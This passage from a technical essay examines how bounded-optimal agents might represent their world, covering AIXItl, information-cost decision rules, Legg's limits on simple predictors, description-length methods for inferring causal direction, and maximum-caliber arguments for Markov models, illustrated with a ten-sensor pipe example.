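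This is little help to an agent that can't upgrade its hardware, and the constant can hide large differences. The full table for the ten-sensor pipe needs 54 times as many numbers as the chain, so the table would meet the standard with k = 54. For twenty sensors the factor is almost 27,000, and no constant is large enough for pipes of every length. An asymptotic standard can therefore distinguish a chain from a table, but not from a model that is always three times as large as the chain.

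### AIXItl and its rivals

AIXItl, Hutter's bounded version of AIXI, considers every policy whose program is at most l bits long and takes at most time t per step. Each policy must output a rating of its own expected reward along with its action. AIXItl admits a policy only if a sufficiently short proof shows that its ratings never overstate its expected reward. At each step, AIXItl runs the admitted policies and takes the action of the one with the highest rating. Hutter proves that no admitted policy has a higher rating than AIXItl.

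Each step takes about t × 2^l time, since there are about 2^l programs to run. The chain's probabilities alone take 152 bits. If l is 152 and each program runs for a microsecond, one step takes about 10²² times the age of the universe.

AIXItl therefore outperforms only rivals that use far less time than it does. Hutter's *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* gives the example of chess, where a time-limited version of AIXI is superior to any brute-force search that takes time t, if AIXI gets time 2^l × t. But a brute-force player could use the extra time to search further ahead. If l is 100 and each position offers thirty moves, it could search about twenty moves further, counting each side's moves separately. To be bounded-optimal, AIXItl would have to beat every program that uses the larger budget, and Hutter's theorem doesn't establish that. It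 could meet the asymptotic standard only with a k of around 2^l, and Russell and Subramanian say they would be happy only with results where k isn't "enormous".

Goertzel calls AIXItl completely infeasible but considers it a useful starting point. He suggests replacing its exhaustive search with one that works well for the goals and environments the agent faces. That seems sensible, but the resulting agent is no longer guaranteed to be the best of all policies within the time and memory limits.

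### A price on information

Ortega (2010), in *A Unified Framework for Resource-Bounded Autonomous Agents Interacting with Unknown Environments*, puts a price on the decision itself. His agent has default probabilities for its options, P₀, and deliberation changes them to P. The agent should choose P to maximise

Σ P(x) × U(x) − α × Σ P(x) × log₂(P(x) / P₀(x))

The first sum is expected utility. The second is relative entropy, which measures in bits how far the agent has moved from its default, and α is the amount of utility subtracted for each bit. To find the best P, we multiply each option's default probability by 2^(U/α) and rescale the results so they add up to one.

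Suppose that closing one of eight valves would stop a leak and earn a reward of 1, and the agent picks a valve at random by default. Choosing the right valve with certainty takes 3 bits. With a penalty of 0.1 per bit, the agent should choose it with probability 0.993. At 0.5 per bit, the penalty for certainty would be 1.5, which is more than the reward, and the best probability falls to 0.36. An optimal agent can therefore be wrong most of the time. As the penalty per bit approaches zero, the rule approaches ordinary maximisation of expected utility.

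Ortega's clearest argument for using relative entropy to measure the resources used in thinking comes from physics. If we use a piston to confine a gas molecule to half its former space, we gain one bit of information about where it is, and the work required is proportional to the number of bits. He also offers a computational argument, which he calls speculative. For sorting and some other problems, computer scientists have proved that the product of time and memory cannot fall below a certain limit. Ortega relates this product to the bits that pass from one step of a computation to the next, but he knows of no proof that computing a function amounts to communicating it.

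The travelling salesman problem shows why the missing proof matters. Specifying one of 6 × 10¹⁶ routes takes about 56 bits, whether the cities lie on a circle, where the shortest route is obvious, or are scattered across a continent. Ortega's rule is a reasonable account of limited attention or imprecise control, but it can assign the same penalty to an easy calculation and a very hard one.

### Value per unit of resource

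Goertzel instead builds resource use into a measure of intelligence. He starts with the average reward that Legg and Hutter proposed, lets the user choose the weights on environments and goals, and divides by the resources consumed:

score = Σ ν(μ) × γ(g, μ) × V × η(Q) / Q

Here ν(μ) is the weight of environment μ, γ(g, μ) is the weight of goal g in that environment, V is the expected reward, and η(Q) is the probability that the agent uses Q units of resources. The sum covers all environments, goals and resource levels, over periods of time that suit each goal.

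On the single task of finding the faulty sensor, Goertzel's measure gives A a score of 0.9 / 10 = 0.09 and B a score of 0.7 / 2 = 0.35. It ranks B higher even on a machine that has 10 seconds available, where bounded optimality ranks A higher. Ranking B higher makes sense if faults keep coming and the agent can start on the next one immediately, because B then totals 3.5 in 10 seconds while A totals 0.9. Ranking A higher makes sense if there is one fault and nothing else to do, because the agent has no use for the 8 seconds that B saves.

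Dividing by Q also has odd effects. An agent that succeeds only 5% of the time but takes a tenth of a second scores 0.5, higher than both A and B. Variation in Q raises the score too, because the formula averages 1/Q rather than Q. An agent that succeeds as often as A but takes either 1 or 19 seconds, with equal probability, still averages 10 seconds but scores 0.47, five times A's score.

Q must also combine time, memory and energy into one number, which requires exchange rates between them. Goertzel does this "for simplicity" and mentions an alternative: treating each resource as a separate objective and looking for agents that no other agent beats on every count. That avoids the exchange rates but often gives no ranking. For example, A is more accurate and B is faster, so neither beats the other on both counts.

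The choice of goals can matter as much as the formula. Suppose the rule that sounds an alarm when sensor 10 goes off uses 1 unit of resources, earns 1 on the alarm task and earns nothing on questions about interventions. An agent with the causal chain earns 1 on both tasks but uses 5 units on each, so it scores 0.2 however the tasks are weighted. The alarm rule scores higher when intervention questions get less than 80% of the weight.

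### Small programs that claim generality

*Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (Legg, 2006) shows that no small agent can predict well everywhere, so we can't avoid these weights by finding one. The paper counts a predictor as having learned a sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes. Any predictor that can learn every sequence with a Kolmogorov complexity of up to n bits must itself have a complexity of at least n bits, give or take a constant that depends on the machine.

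The proof builds on the sequence Putnam used against computable predictors, in which every symbol is the opposite of the prediction. The program that generates this sequence is only slightly longer than the predictor, so a 500-bit predictor fails on some sequence whose complexity is only slightly more than 500 bits. Legg also describes a predictor that nearly reaches the limit. It stores the number of programs of up to n bits that produce endless output, which takes slightly more than n bits, and uses this number to tell when it has output from all of them.

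The theorem restricts the program the agent starts with, not the information it later stores. Small predictors can still learn some very complex sequences. For example, a short program can learn any repeating pattern, however long.

Sequences that only large predictors can learn are extremely slow to compute. Legg shows that one short predictor can learn every sequence whose nth symbol, once n is large enough, takes fewer than 2ⁿ steps to compute, which surely includes any readings a pipe will produce. But the predictor works by running every program of up to n bits for 2^(n+1) steps, which takes about 4 trillion steps by the twentieth reading. Much like AIXItl, the agent's program can be this short only because it runs for so long.

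An agent that is short of both time and memory can't make this trade. Legg notes that his argument still holds if complexity includes time or memory, because reversing a prediction takes almost no extra time or memory. Any small, fast agent will therefore fail on some sequence that another small, fast program can generate. An agent that prefers causal networks is choosing which patterns to miss, and that may be a bad choice if its world doesn't consist of separable mechanisms.

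Legg extends the conclusion to agents that act for reward, since they must predict the rewards of their actions. He also proves that any consistent system of axioms has a limit, which he puts at around 1,000 bits. Beyond that limit, the system cannot prove that any particular predictor is this general, even if the predictor is. His doctoral thesis, *Machine Super Intelligence* (2008), presents these results as constraints on any attempt to turn universal theories into practical algorithms.

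### Memory costs inside a causal model

The definitions so far account for limited resources from outside the agent's decision problem, through a deadline, a penalty or a divisor. *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (Benthall and Lujan, 2026) includes the limits in the problem itself, as part of a causal graph. The graph has nodes for decisions and utilities as well as ordinary variables, and each decision can depend only on the nodes with arrows into it. If no arrow leads from the past to a decision, the agent must make that decision without memory.

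Benthall and Lujan give the example of a consumer whose income has a lasting part and a temporary part. The consumer sees only the total money available and must decide how much to spend, how to update a stored estimate of the lasting part, and how accurately to preserve that estimate. Between periods the estimate picks up random noise of size r, and preserving it reduces utility by 1/r, so halving the noise doubles the loss. They compare this to a firm paying for cloud storage.

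In a simpler case, suppose such an agent can choose its memory's noise level, r. It loses r² by acting on the noisy memory and c/r by preserving it, where c is larger when storage takes more resources. The total loss is smallest when r³ = c/2. The best noise level is 1 when c = 2 and 0.1 when c = 0.002, so a thousandfold fall in c justifies only a tenfold improvement in accuracy.

In standard models of hidden states, the agent's beliefs are usually assumed to summarise everything useful in its past observations. Benthall and Lujan drop this assumption so that they can represent agents that forget, or for which remembering takes too many resources. They set out the problem of limited memory resources but don't solve it, and they don't claim that every such problem has an efficient solution. Their example also leaves out the computing the consumer would need to find the three best rules. The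 graph is the researcher's description of the consumer and its surroundings, and the consumer could follow the rules without storing any causal network.

### What an optimality claim has to name

The disagreement over A and B disappears once we say whether the machine can run for 10 seconds, what a second is worth, and whether more faults are waiting. Any claim that a representation is optimal must likewise specify the machine, its time and memory budget, the environments and their probabilities, and the goals and their weights. Goertzel's advice that any intelligent system will do well to approximate algorithmic Markov models specifies none of these, so nobody can test it as a claim about optimality.

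For the pipe, we could make the claim precise by choosing a machine with room for nineteen probabilities and time for nine steps per question, and testing it on the 180 questions about interventions. The chain answers them all correctly, so no program can be more accurate. A machine with room for only two probabilities can also answer every question correctly if every link copies its neighbour with probability 0.9, because a short formula is then enough. When the engineer forces sensor i on, a sensor d places downstream is on with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8^d, and every upstream sensor is on with probability 0.5. The formula replaces both the list of nineteen probabilities and the link-by-link calculation. If the links differ in reliability, the formula gives wrong answers, and the larger machine with the chain does better.

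## Choosing a causal graph by its description length

The chain answers all 180 questions about interventions correctly only if its arrows point downstream, but the reversed chain and eight other graphs fit passive readings just as well. Statisticians call these ten graphs Markov equivalent. Each graph starts at a different sensor, with arrows running outwards from it along the pipe, and each needs 19 numbers.

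Readings can still rule out many other graphs. For example, if arrows from sensors 4 and 6 both pointed at sensor 5, those two sensors would be independent and match half the time, but they match 82% of the time.

The ten equivalent graphs still predict different results for interventions. If the arrows start at sensor 5, for example, jamming it changes the readings of the sensors on both sides. An agent that can only observe needs a further assumption to choose among the graphs. Janzing and Schölkopf (2008), in *Causal inference using the algorithmic Markov condition*, proposed one based on the lengths of programs.

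### Shared information in place of correlation

The usual causal Markov condition requires each variable to be statistically independent of everything it doesn't affect, once we know its direct causes. Checking this takes many samples from the same source. Janzing and Schölkopf wanted a condition that also applies to single objects, such as two texts when we suspect that one author copied from the other. They therefore replaced statistical dependence with algorithmic mutual information:

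I(x : y) = K(x) + K(y) − K(x, y)

This is the number of bits we save by describing x and y together. If it is well above zero, they infer that one object influenced the other or that something else influenced both. A long overlap doesn't justify this inference if the shared part has a short description. Suppose two people each write down the same 1,000 binary digits of π. A short program prints them, so the two strings share little information, and the match could be a coincidence.

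The algorithmic Markov condition is the requirement that defines Goertzel's networks: given its direct causes, an object shares no further information with anything it doesn't affect. Janzing and Schölkopf prove that this is equivalent to a sum:

K(x₁, …, xₙ) = K(x₁ | pa₁\*) + … + K(xₙ | paₙ\*), up to a constant

Here paⱼ\* is the shortest program that outputs the direct causes of xⱼ, and K(x | p) is the length of the shortest program that outputs x given p as input.

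If we take 1,000 snapshots of the pipe, each sensor's record is a string of 1,000 bits. Sensor 1's record takes about 1,000 bits to describe, and each of the others takes about 470 given its neighbour's record. The total is about 5,220 bits, which is also the length of the shortest joint description of the records. If we delete the arrow from sensor 5 to sensor 6, sensor 6's record takes 1,000 bits and the total rises to about 5,750. That is longer than the shortest joint description, so the graph without the arrow fails the condition.

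Janzing and Schölkopf derive the condition from a model of causation in which a short program computes each object from its direct causes and an independent noise input.

Since Kolmogorov complexity is uncomputable, an agent can't check the condition exactly, and even a rough check may take too long. For example, a text and its encrypted version are causally linked and share much information, but if the cipher is good enough, no efficient method can detect this without the key.

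### A graph with every arrow

Any graph with enough arrows satisfies the algorithmic Markov condition. For any two strings, K(x, y) = K(x) + K(y | x\*) up to a constant. We can extend this to ten strings by describing each one given all those before it. A graph in which every sensor receives an arrow from all the sensors before it therefore satisfies the condition whatever the readings are. Such a graph has 45 arrows, and there is one for each of the 3,628,800 possible orders of the sensors.

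The condition therefore limits which arrows we can leave out but doesn't require us to leave any out. An agent could satisfy it and still store 1,023 numbers. The statistical theory of causation adds a preference, called faithfulness, for graphs whose structure implies every independence in the data. That removes 36 of the 45 arrows, but only because each sensor in the pipe is exactly independent of everything further upstream once we know its neighbours' readings. If every sensor also had a faint effect on all those downstream, faithfulness would keep all 45 arrows, and the agent would have to merge states or drop weak links to save memory.

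The condition also can't determine which way the arrows point. The same identity gives K(x) + K(y | x\*) = K(y) + K(x | y\*), so both directions have the same total. Marx and Vreeken (2021) note in *Formally Justifying MDL-based Inference of Cause and Effect* that the condition can therefore identify only a class of Markov equivalent graphs.

### Describing each mechanism separately

To choose within the class, Janzing and Schölkopf add a second postulate, which they credit to Lemeire and Dirkx. It concerns the mechanisms, meaning the probability rules for each variable given its direct causes, and not the data. In the true graph, the mechanisms share no algorithmic information, so the shortest description of the whole distribution consists of the shortest descriptions of the mechanisms, one after another:

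K(P(X₁, …, Xₙ)) = K(P(X₁ | PA₁)) + … + K(P(Xₙ | PAₙ)), up to a constant

If X causes Y, it follows that

K(P(X)) + K(P(Y | X)) ≤ K(P(Y)) + K(P(X | Y)), up to a constant

Janzing and Schölkopf illustrate this with an on/off variable that shifts a bell curve. Suppose a valve is open half the time, and a pressure gauge downstream reads around 3 when the valve is shut and around 7 when it is open, with a spread of 1 in both cases. Describing the mechanism from valve to pressure takes three numbers: the midpoint (5), the shift to either side (2) and the spread (1).

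We can also describe the same distribution with the arrow reversed. The pressure readings have two humps, and describing them takes all three numbers. The probability that the valve is open, given the pressure, is an S-shaped curve with its midpoint at 5 and a steepness of shift / spread² = 2. The midpoint and steepness follow from the first three numbers, but a separate description of the curve must state them again. At 8 bits per number, the reversed model takes 40 bits and the true one takes 24. The 16 extra bits repeat information from the description of the pressure readings, which is reason enough to doubt the reversed arrow even without comparing the two models.

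Pressure could control a valve, but then nothing would force the midpoint of the S-shaped curve to lie exactly between the two humps. If the midpoint were at 6, the readings for each valve position would no longer form a single bell curve, and the reversed arrow would be plausible.

*Toward Universal Laws of Outlier Propagation* (2025) restates the link between the two postulates. If we add the mechanisms to the graph as objects with no causes, the algorithmic Markov condition implies that they are independent of one another.

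### A procedure a computer can run

In practice, researchers replace Kolmogorov complexity with description length:

1. Assume that X causes Y. From fixed families of models, choose one for X and one for Y given X.
2. Add up the bits needed to state both models, the data on X, and the data on Y given X.
3. Do the same with X and Y swapped.
4. Choose the direction with the smaller total. If the totals are equal, make no decision.

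The postulate concerns only distributions, whereas this procedure also counts the bits for the data. Marx and Vreeken prove that the two still make the same choice on average if we measure everything in Kolmogorov complexity. The expected total for "X causes Y" is K(P(X)) + K(P(Y | X)) plus the entropy of the joint distribution, which is the same in both directions and so cancels. Their paper contains no experiments, and the guarantee holds for a practical method only to the extent that its model families can represent the true mechanisms. They also warn against codes that use the data on a mechanism's input to describe the mechanism. Such a code can save the repeated bits in the wrong direction, and the difference between the directions may disappear.

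Budhathoki and Vreeken (2017), in *Causal Inference by Stochastic Complexity*, avoid having to choose a number of bits per parameter. Their measure is

stochastic complexity = −log₂(best fit) + log₂ R

The best fit is the highest probability that any model in the family gives to the data. R is the sum of the best fits over every possible dataset of the same size, so a family that can fit any dataset well has a large R. The complexity of Y given X is calculated by splitting the data on Y by the value of X and adding up the complexities of the parts.

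### Two adjacent sensors

Suppose the agent watches only sensors 1 and 2. It needs three numbers whichever way the arrow runs, so it can't choose a direction by counting parameters. In the original pipe, where sensor 1 is on half the time, the numbers themselves are also the same in both directions (0.5, 0.9 and 0.1), so no code based on them could separate the two models.

The numbers differ if sensor 1 is on only 20% of the time.

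| | Sensor 1 causes sensor 2 | Sensor 2 causes sensor 1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chance that the cause is on | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| Chance that the effect is on when the cause is on | 0.90 | 0.69 |
| Chance that the effect is on when the cause is off | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| Bits for the model, at 8 per number | 24 | 24 |
| Chance that sensor 1 is on after the engineer forces sensor 2 on | 0.20 | 0.69 |

Both models still take 24 bits and fit the readings equally well. Budhathoki and Vreeken's method does choose between them, but on weak grounds. With two on/off variables, their formulas give totals that differ only in the R terms, which depend on how often each variable is on. The method always chooses as the cause the variable with the more uneven split between on and off. Here it correctly chooses sensor 1, but after 1,000 snapshots the two totals are both about 1,200 bits and differ by only 0.13 bits.

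A different fault would reverse the answer. Suppose sensor 1 is on half the time, and sensor 2 comes on in half the cases where sensor 1 is off. Sensor 2 is then on 70% of the time overall, and the method chooses it as the cause, by about the same tiny margin.

An intervention gives much stronger evidence. Each time the engineer forces sensor 2 on, the state of sensor 1 provides an average of 0.74 bits of evidence for the true model. Ten trials typically favour it by about 170 to 1. On the full pipe, this also determines the direction of every other arrow, because only one of the ten equivalent graphs has an arrow from sensor 1 to sensor 2.

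### Results on real pairs

The standard test is the Tübingen benchmark, a collection of real pairs of measurements whose causal direction researchers already know. Budhathoki and Vreeken chose the right direction for about 67% of 95 pairs. Guessing would usually score between 40% and 60%, so the method does better than chance. It was right on all of the 21 pairs where the total description lengths of the two directions differed most, and on 80% of the 45% of pairs with the largest differences. An agent could therefore rely on the method when the difference is large and intervene only when it is small.

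Dhir, Power and van der Wilk (2024), in *Bivariate Causal Discovery using Bayesian Model Selection*, start from probabilities instead of codes. If a model family is flexible enough, its best member fits the data equally well in both causal directions. They therefore give each direction a prior over its possible mechanisms, with the cause and the mechanism independent. They then compare the average probability that each prior gives to the data. This method is closely related to description length because −log₂ of that average is a code length.

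Dhir and colleagues report AUROC, the chance that a method ranks a random pair with one true direction above a random pair with the other. Guessing scores 50%. Their method scored 78.3% on the Tübingen pairs and between 81.9% and 98.9% on four synthetic collections. When they generated data from the method's own priors, its estimated error rate was about zero. The lower score on real pairs suggests that real mechanisms often don't resemble the prior. They prove that their estimate of the error rate stays accurate only when this mismatch is small.

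More recent methods use more flexible models or try to measure the cause better. *Identifying Causal Direction via Variational Bayesian Compression* (Tran, Duong and colleagues, 2025) computes code lengths for neural networks. It reports perfect accuracy on five of the simpler synthetic collections and describes its AUROC on the Tübingen pairs as close to ideal. *Identifying Causal Direction via Dense Functional Classes* (2025) presents LCUBE, which fits smooth curves made of cubic pieces.

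In *Bivariate Causal Discovery Using Rate-Distortion MDL*, Brogueira and Figueiredo (2026) report much lower figures for both on the Tübingen pairs. They also introduce their own method and compare it with 17 others, including SLOPE, a description-length method from 2017.

| Method | Accuracy | AUROC | Source of the figures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stochastic complexity | about 67% | not reported | Budhathoki and Vreeken |
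| Bayesian model selection | not reported | 78.3% | Dhir and colleagues |
| Neural network code lengths | not reported | 76.0% | Brogueira and Figueiredo |
| LCUBE | 58.9% | 58.0% | Brogueira and Figueiredo |
| SLOPE | 73.3% | 80.5% | Brogueira and Figueiredo |
| Rate-distortion method | 71.9% | 82.0% | Brogueira and Figueiredo |

The rows come from different test set-ups, so small differences mean little. Brogueira and Figueiredo also object that the Bayesian and neural network methods train on the benchmark data. Still, accuracy rose by only about five percentage points in the nine years after Budhathoki and Vreeken's result. At 72% accuracy, an agent orienting nine unrelated links would get them all right about one time in twenty.

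Brogueira and Figueiredo also doubt that the earlier methods test the postulate. The theory adds the bits for the cause to the bits for the mechanism, but these methods describe the cause with a crude stock distribution, such as a uniform or Gaussian. In four of them, the cause's part of the score alone had an AUROC between 49.0% and 55.6%, where 50% is chance, so nearly all their success came from comparing how well a curve fitted in each direction. That success could reflect the benchmark's curves and noise rather than independent mechanisms.

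Their own method estimates how many bits the cause needs at a suitable level of precision. Both parts of its score are informative, and in theory, if one part favours the wrong direction, the other should favour the right one more strongly. But the two parts disagreed on about 30% of the benchmark, and the total was right in only 58% of those cases. In one synthetic collection where LCUBE got every pair right, the method got just 6% right, which is so far below 50% that the shorter description must have reliably favoured the wrong direction.

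### When mechanisms share information

The independence of mechanisms is an assumption about the world, and the best argument for it is that we can change a cause and its mechanism separately. In Budhathoki and Vreeken's example, moving a solar cell into the shade reduces the light it receives but not its efficiency, and installing a better cell raises the efficiency without changing the light. It is hard to think of a way to change the distribution of power output without also changing what we can infer about the light from the output. Marx and Vreeken also point out that lifting a city into the air would change its temperature, but turning on the heating in every house wouldn't change its altitude. If separate processes set the cause and the mechanism, any match between them would be a coincidence.

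That argument is weaker when someone has designed the parts to fit together. Janzing and Schölkopf mention two machines that emit the same string because one engineer designed both. The pipe has the same problem if all nine links copy their neighbours with probability 0.9 because the sensors came from one factory. A single number then describes all nine links, so the mechanisms share information, and under a strict reading of the postulate we would reject the true chain.

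Janzing and Schölkopf address this by measuring shared information relative to background knowledge. Two unrelated people have very similar genomes because both are human, so only further similarities suggest that two people are related. Likewise, an agent that has the factory's specifications would find that the links share no further information. But the agent has to know what to count as background knowledge, and the postulate doesn't help with that.

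Calibration can violate the assumption of independent mechanisms even with a single link. If an engineer sets a sensor's threshold to suit the usual flow, the sensor's mechanism contains information about its cause. Language may be another difficult case, since writers adapt what they write to their readers. *Causality for Natural Language Processing* (2025) notes that researchers usually make the assumption with physical processes in mind, and that it may not always hold in practice. The paper therefore uses description length to test the assumption on language data.

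When no graph satisfies the postulate, Janzing and Schölkopf reject them all and infer a hidden common cause, a biased sample or a causal loop. This is a useful warning for an agent that doesn't know about a power supply shared by sensors 3 and 8. But it also makes the postulate hard to refute, because we can always blame a failure on something we haven't observed.

In other cases, both directions satisfy the postulate. Marx and Vreeken's example is a straight-line relationship in which the cause and the noise both follow bell curves. The reversed relationship has the same form, so the description lengths give no reason to prefer either direction.

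The postulate is also hard to apply to small models. Janzing and Schölkopf admit some unease about the Kolmogorov complexity of a "true" distribution. A coin might land heads with a probability that no program can compute, but it would be strange to call the coin infinitely complex. They suggest stating probabilities only to a limited accuracy, which makes the distribution of any on/off variable simple. But that leaves little difference in complexity for the postulate to compare. A model of two sensors takes 24 bits, and the inequality between the two directions holds only up to a constant that could easily be larger than that.

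## Goertzel's argument from missing information to causal networks

The algorithmic Markov condition helps an agent judge causal graphs, but it doesn't explain why a mind should use them in the first place. In his 2020 paper, Goertzel looks for the reason in physics. Physicists often know only a few averages about a system, and they have a standard method for guessing the rest. Goertzel argues that the same method, applied to computer programs, leads to causal networks:

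1. An agent that knows only some averages should adopt the probability distribution with the highest entropy among those that fit.
2. If the system changes over time, the agent should do the same for whole histories. The entropy of a distribution over histories is called its caliber.
3. If the agent knows how often each state follows each other state, the process with the highest caliber is a Markov process.
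4. Program length can play the role in computing that energy plays in physics, so caliber has an algorithmic counterpart.
5. Processes that satisfy the algorithmic Markov condition have the highest algorithmic caliber.
6. A mind should therefore model its surroundings, and plan its actions, as algorithmic Markov networks, as nearly as its resources allow.

There are good arguments for maximising entropy, and physicists have proved the result about Markov processes. The link between length and energy is only an analogy, and the claim about algorithmic caliber is a conjecture.

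### Adding as little as possible

Suppose an agent knows only that sensors 1 and 2 are each on half the time. If they always match, a pair of readings has an entropy of 1 bit. If they match 90% of the time, the entropy is 1.47 bits, and if they are unrelated, it is 2 bits. Under the principle of maximum entropy, the agent should assume they are unrelated, because any other assumption adds a link it has no evidence for.

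The physicist E. T. Jaynes defended this principle in 1957 as a way of staying ignorant about everything the data don't settle. *Maximum Caliber* (Dixit, Wagoner and colleagues, 2017) reports that critics asked whose ignorance this was, and why it should matter in a science that can measure entropy. It favors a 1980 argument by Shore and Johnson, who showed that no other procedure for such inferences is consistent with the basic rules of probability. Their argument justifies only the method. An agent that starts from the wrong model or leaves out an important average can reason correctly and still reach wrong conclusions.

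Maximum caliber, which Jaynes also proposed, applies the principle to paths. A path is a complete history, such as 1,000 readings of a sensor in order, and the agent maximises

caliber = −Σ p(path) × log₂ p(path)

Dixit and colleagues give the example of road traffic. If we know only how many cars a year go from Chicago to New York, we can use maximum caliber to estimate the traffic on each road between them. The method also predicts how the flow of a few diffusing particles varies around its average, which the usual law of diffusion can't do, and laboratory experiments matched the prediction. In such cases, though, scientists already had a good idea of which averages mattered.

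### From pair frequencies to a Markov chain

*Markov processes follow from the principle of Maximum Caliber* (Ge, Pressé and colleagues, 2012) derives what the method gives for different kinds of data. If the agent knows only how much time the system spends in each state, the method gives a series of independent draws, like repeated throws of one die. If the agent knows how often each state follows each other state, it gives a Markov process.

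To derive the pairwise result, write N(m, n) for the number of times that state n follows state m along a path. The data fix the average of each N(m, n). We maximise the caliber with one multiplier λ(m, n) for each of these averages, and setting the derivative to zero gives

p(path) ∝ exp(−Σ λ(m, n) × N(m, n))

The exponent is a sum over the steps of the path, so the probability is a product with one factor per step:

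p(r₀, r₁, …, rₙ) ∝ w(r₀, r₁) × w(r₁, r₂) × … × w(rₙ₋₁, rₙ)

No factor links readings that are more than one step apart, so once we know the present reading, knowing the earlier ones doesn't improve our prediction of the next. Ge and colleagues also require the probabilities for the first 100 readings to be the same whether the agent watches for 100 readings or 101. The factors therefore don't change as the path gets longer, and they can serve as fixed transition probabilities.

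Take one sensor watched over time. In 40% of successive pairs it is on both times, in 40% it is off both times, and the two kinds of switch make up 10% each. The sensor is on half the time, so the chance that it stays on is 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8, and the chance that it stays off is the same. *The refractory period matters* (2020), a paper on brain waves, gives the entropy per step of a long Markov chain:

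−Σ P(state) × P(next | state) × log₂ P(next | state)

Here this comes to 0.8 × 0.322 + 0.2 × 2.322, or 0.722 bits.

No process with the same pair frequencies has a higher path entropy. The entropy of a path is the entropy of its first reading plus the uncertainty of each later reading given everything before it. On average, knowing more of the past never increases that uncertainty. The uncertainty per step is therefore at most 0.722 bits, which is the uncertainty when we know only the previous reading. The Markov chain reaches this limit at every step.

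The basic theorem assumes the chain is equally likely to start in any state, which suits this sensor but not one that is on 20% of the time. Ge and colleagues handle such cases by fixing the first state, and the result is still a Markov process. They also show that the method gives the same transition probabilities as simple counting. If the sensor was on 500 times and stayed on 400 of those times, both give a 0.8 probability of staying on.

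### The data decide the memory

Now suppose a timer keeps the sensor alternately on for five readings and off for five. The pair frequencies are again 0.4, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.4. After five "on" readings, the Markov chain gives a probability of 0.8 that the sensor will stay on, but the timer always turns it off. The agent can correct this error by recording longer blocks of readings.

| What the agent records | Process with the highest caliber | Entropy per step |
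| --- | --- | --- |
| Share of time on | Independent draws | 1 bit |
| Frequencies of pairs | Markov chain | 0.722 bits |
| Frequencies of triples | Process that remembers two readings | 0.649 bits |
| Frequencies of blocks of six | The timer itself | 0 bits |

Ge and colleagues note that their treatment extends to processes with a finite memory, and Goertzel relies on this. But some ordinary data lead to a model without finite memory. If the agent knows the mean and variance of the number of "on" readings in a day, the distribution with the highest caliber generally links every reading to every other, because the variance depends on all of them together. Dixit and colleagues allow such constraints and say that they often give more accurate models for small systems. The Markov form therefore results from recording events close together in time, and can't by itself show that the world has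 a short memory.

The same holds for the layout of the pipe. If the agent records how often each pair of neighbouring sensors agrees in a snapshot, maximum entropy gives exactly the chain of ten sensors, which takes only 19 numbers. This is the best case for Goertzel's approach, because it produces a compact network without assuming one. But if the agent records how often each complete snapshot follows each other one, it gets a Markov process with 1,024 × 1,023 transition probabilities, or more than a million. The network's links therefore depend on what the agent chose to measure.

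### Short memory and causal direction

Even when a process has no memory, we may not know what causes what. Suppose a hidden pump trips sensor 3 immediately and sensor 8 one step later. Sensor 3's reading then helps to predict sensor 8's next reading, but jamming sensor 3 has no effect on sensor 8. A Markov process fitted to the two sensors would help an agent predict sensor 8's readings but mislead it about the effect of intervening on sensor 3.

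Caliber can't even distinguish a process from a film of it run backwards. Ebtekar and Hutter (2023), in *Foundations of algorithmic thermodynamics*, give the formula for reversed transitions, which follows from Bayes' rule:

P(earlier | later) = P(later | earlier) × P(earlier) / P(later)

For the sensor, the probability that it was on one step before an "on" reading is 0.8 × 0.5 / 0.5, or 0.8, so the reversed chain is identical to the original. Reversing other processes can change the transition probabilities but never the caliber, because each path keeps its probability and only the order of its readings changes. Likewise, the ten equivalent graphs for the pipe all have the same entropy, so maximising entropy gives no reason to prefer the one whose arrows point downstream.

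Maximum entropy sometimes conflicts with what we know about causes. Suppose an agent knows nothing about two valves, so it gives each a 0.5 probability of being open. It then learns that an alarm downstream sounds half the time when both valves are open and never otherwise. This makes five possible outcomes, because both valves can be open with or without the alarm sounding. Maximum entropy gives each outcome a probability of 0.2, so the probability that both valves are open rises from 0.25 to 0.4. The probability that any one valve is open rises to 0.6, and the valves are no longer independent, since 0.6 × 0.6 is only 0.36. But the alarm doesn't affect the valves, so learning how it works shouldn't change these probabilities.

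*Credal Networks under Maximum Entropy* (2013) describes unwanted dependencies of this kind and instead maximises the entropy one stage at a time. *Causal versions of Maximum Entropy and Principle of Insufficient Reason* (2021) discusses a similar rule, which maximises the entropy of the cause first, then the entropy of the effect given the cause. In the alarm example, this keeps each valve's probability at 0.5. The total entropy is then 2.25 bits, compared with 2.32 under the ordinary method, so the distribution that makes causal sense does not have the highest entropy.

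In processes that unfold over time, the consistency condition that Ge and colleagues use has a similar effect, because it prevents later events from changing the probabilities of earlier ones. *Nonequilibrium thermodynamics of the asymmetric Sherrington-Kirkpatrick model* (2022), which studies networks of interacting on/off units, states that entropy maximisation needs such requirements in causal network models. These remedies all give the method the causal order in advance, so an agent that doesn't yet know that order can't learn it this way.

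### Program length as energy

To get from sensors to programs, Goertzel relies on the mathematician Kohtaro Tadaki. In physics, a system at temperature T is less likely to be in a state with high energy, and the probability falls exponentially as the energy rises. Tadaki (2008), in *A statistical mechanical interpretation of algorithmic information theory*, builds on a suggestion by Calude and Stay to replace states with programs and energy with program length. Each program p of length |p| gets the weight

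2^(−|p| / T)

The usual quantities of physics then have counterparts. The partition function Z is the sum of all the weights, the energy E is the average program length, the free energy is −T log₂ Z, and the entropy is E / T + log₂ Z.

At T = 1, the weights are those of Solomonoff's prior. Lower temperatures favour short programs more strongly. In the earlier example of programs with 10, 12 and 20 bits, the shortest has 80% of the weight at T = 1 and 94% at T = 0.5. Tadaki also proves that temperature acts as a compression rate. If T is a computable number between 0 and 1, the first million binary digits of Z take roughly T million bits to describe, and the same holds for the free energy, energy and entropy.

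The analogy offers a new way to justify a simplicity prior. If an agent knows only the average length of the programs that might be at work, the highest-entropy distribution has Tadaki's form. But this doesn't quite justify Solomonoff's prior, which corresponds to T = 1. Tadaki proves that the energy and the entropy are both infinite at that temperature, so Solomonoff's weights don't maximize entropy for any finite average length.

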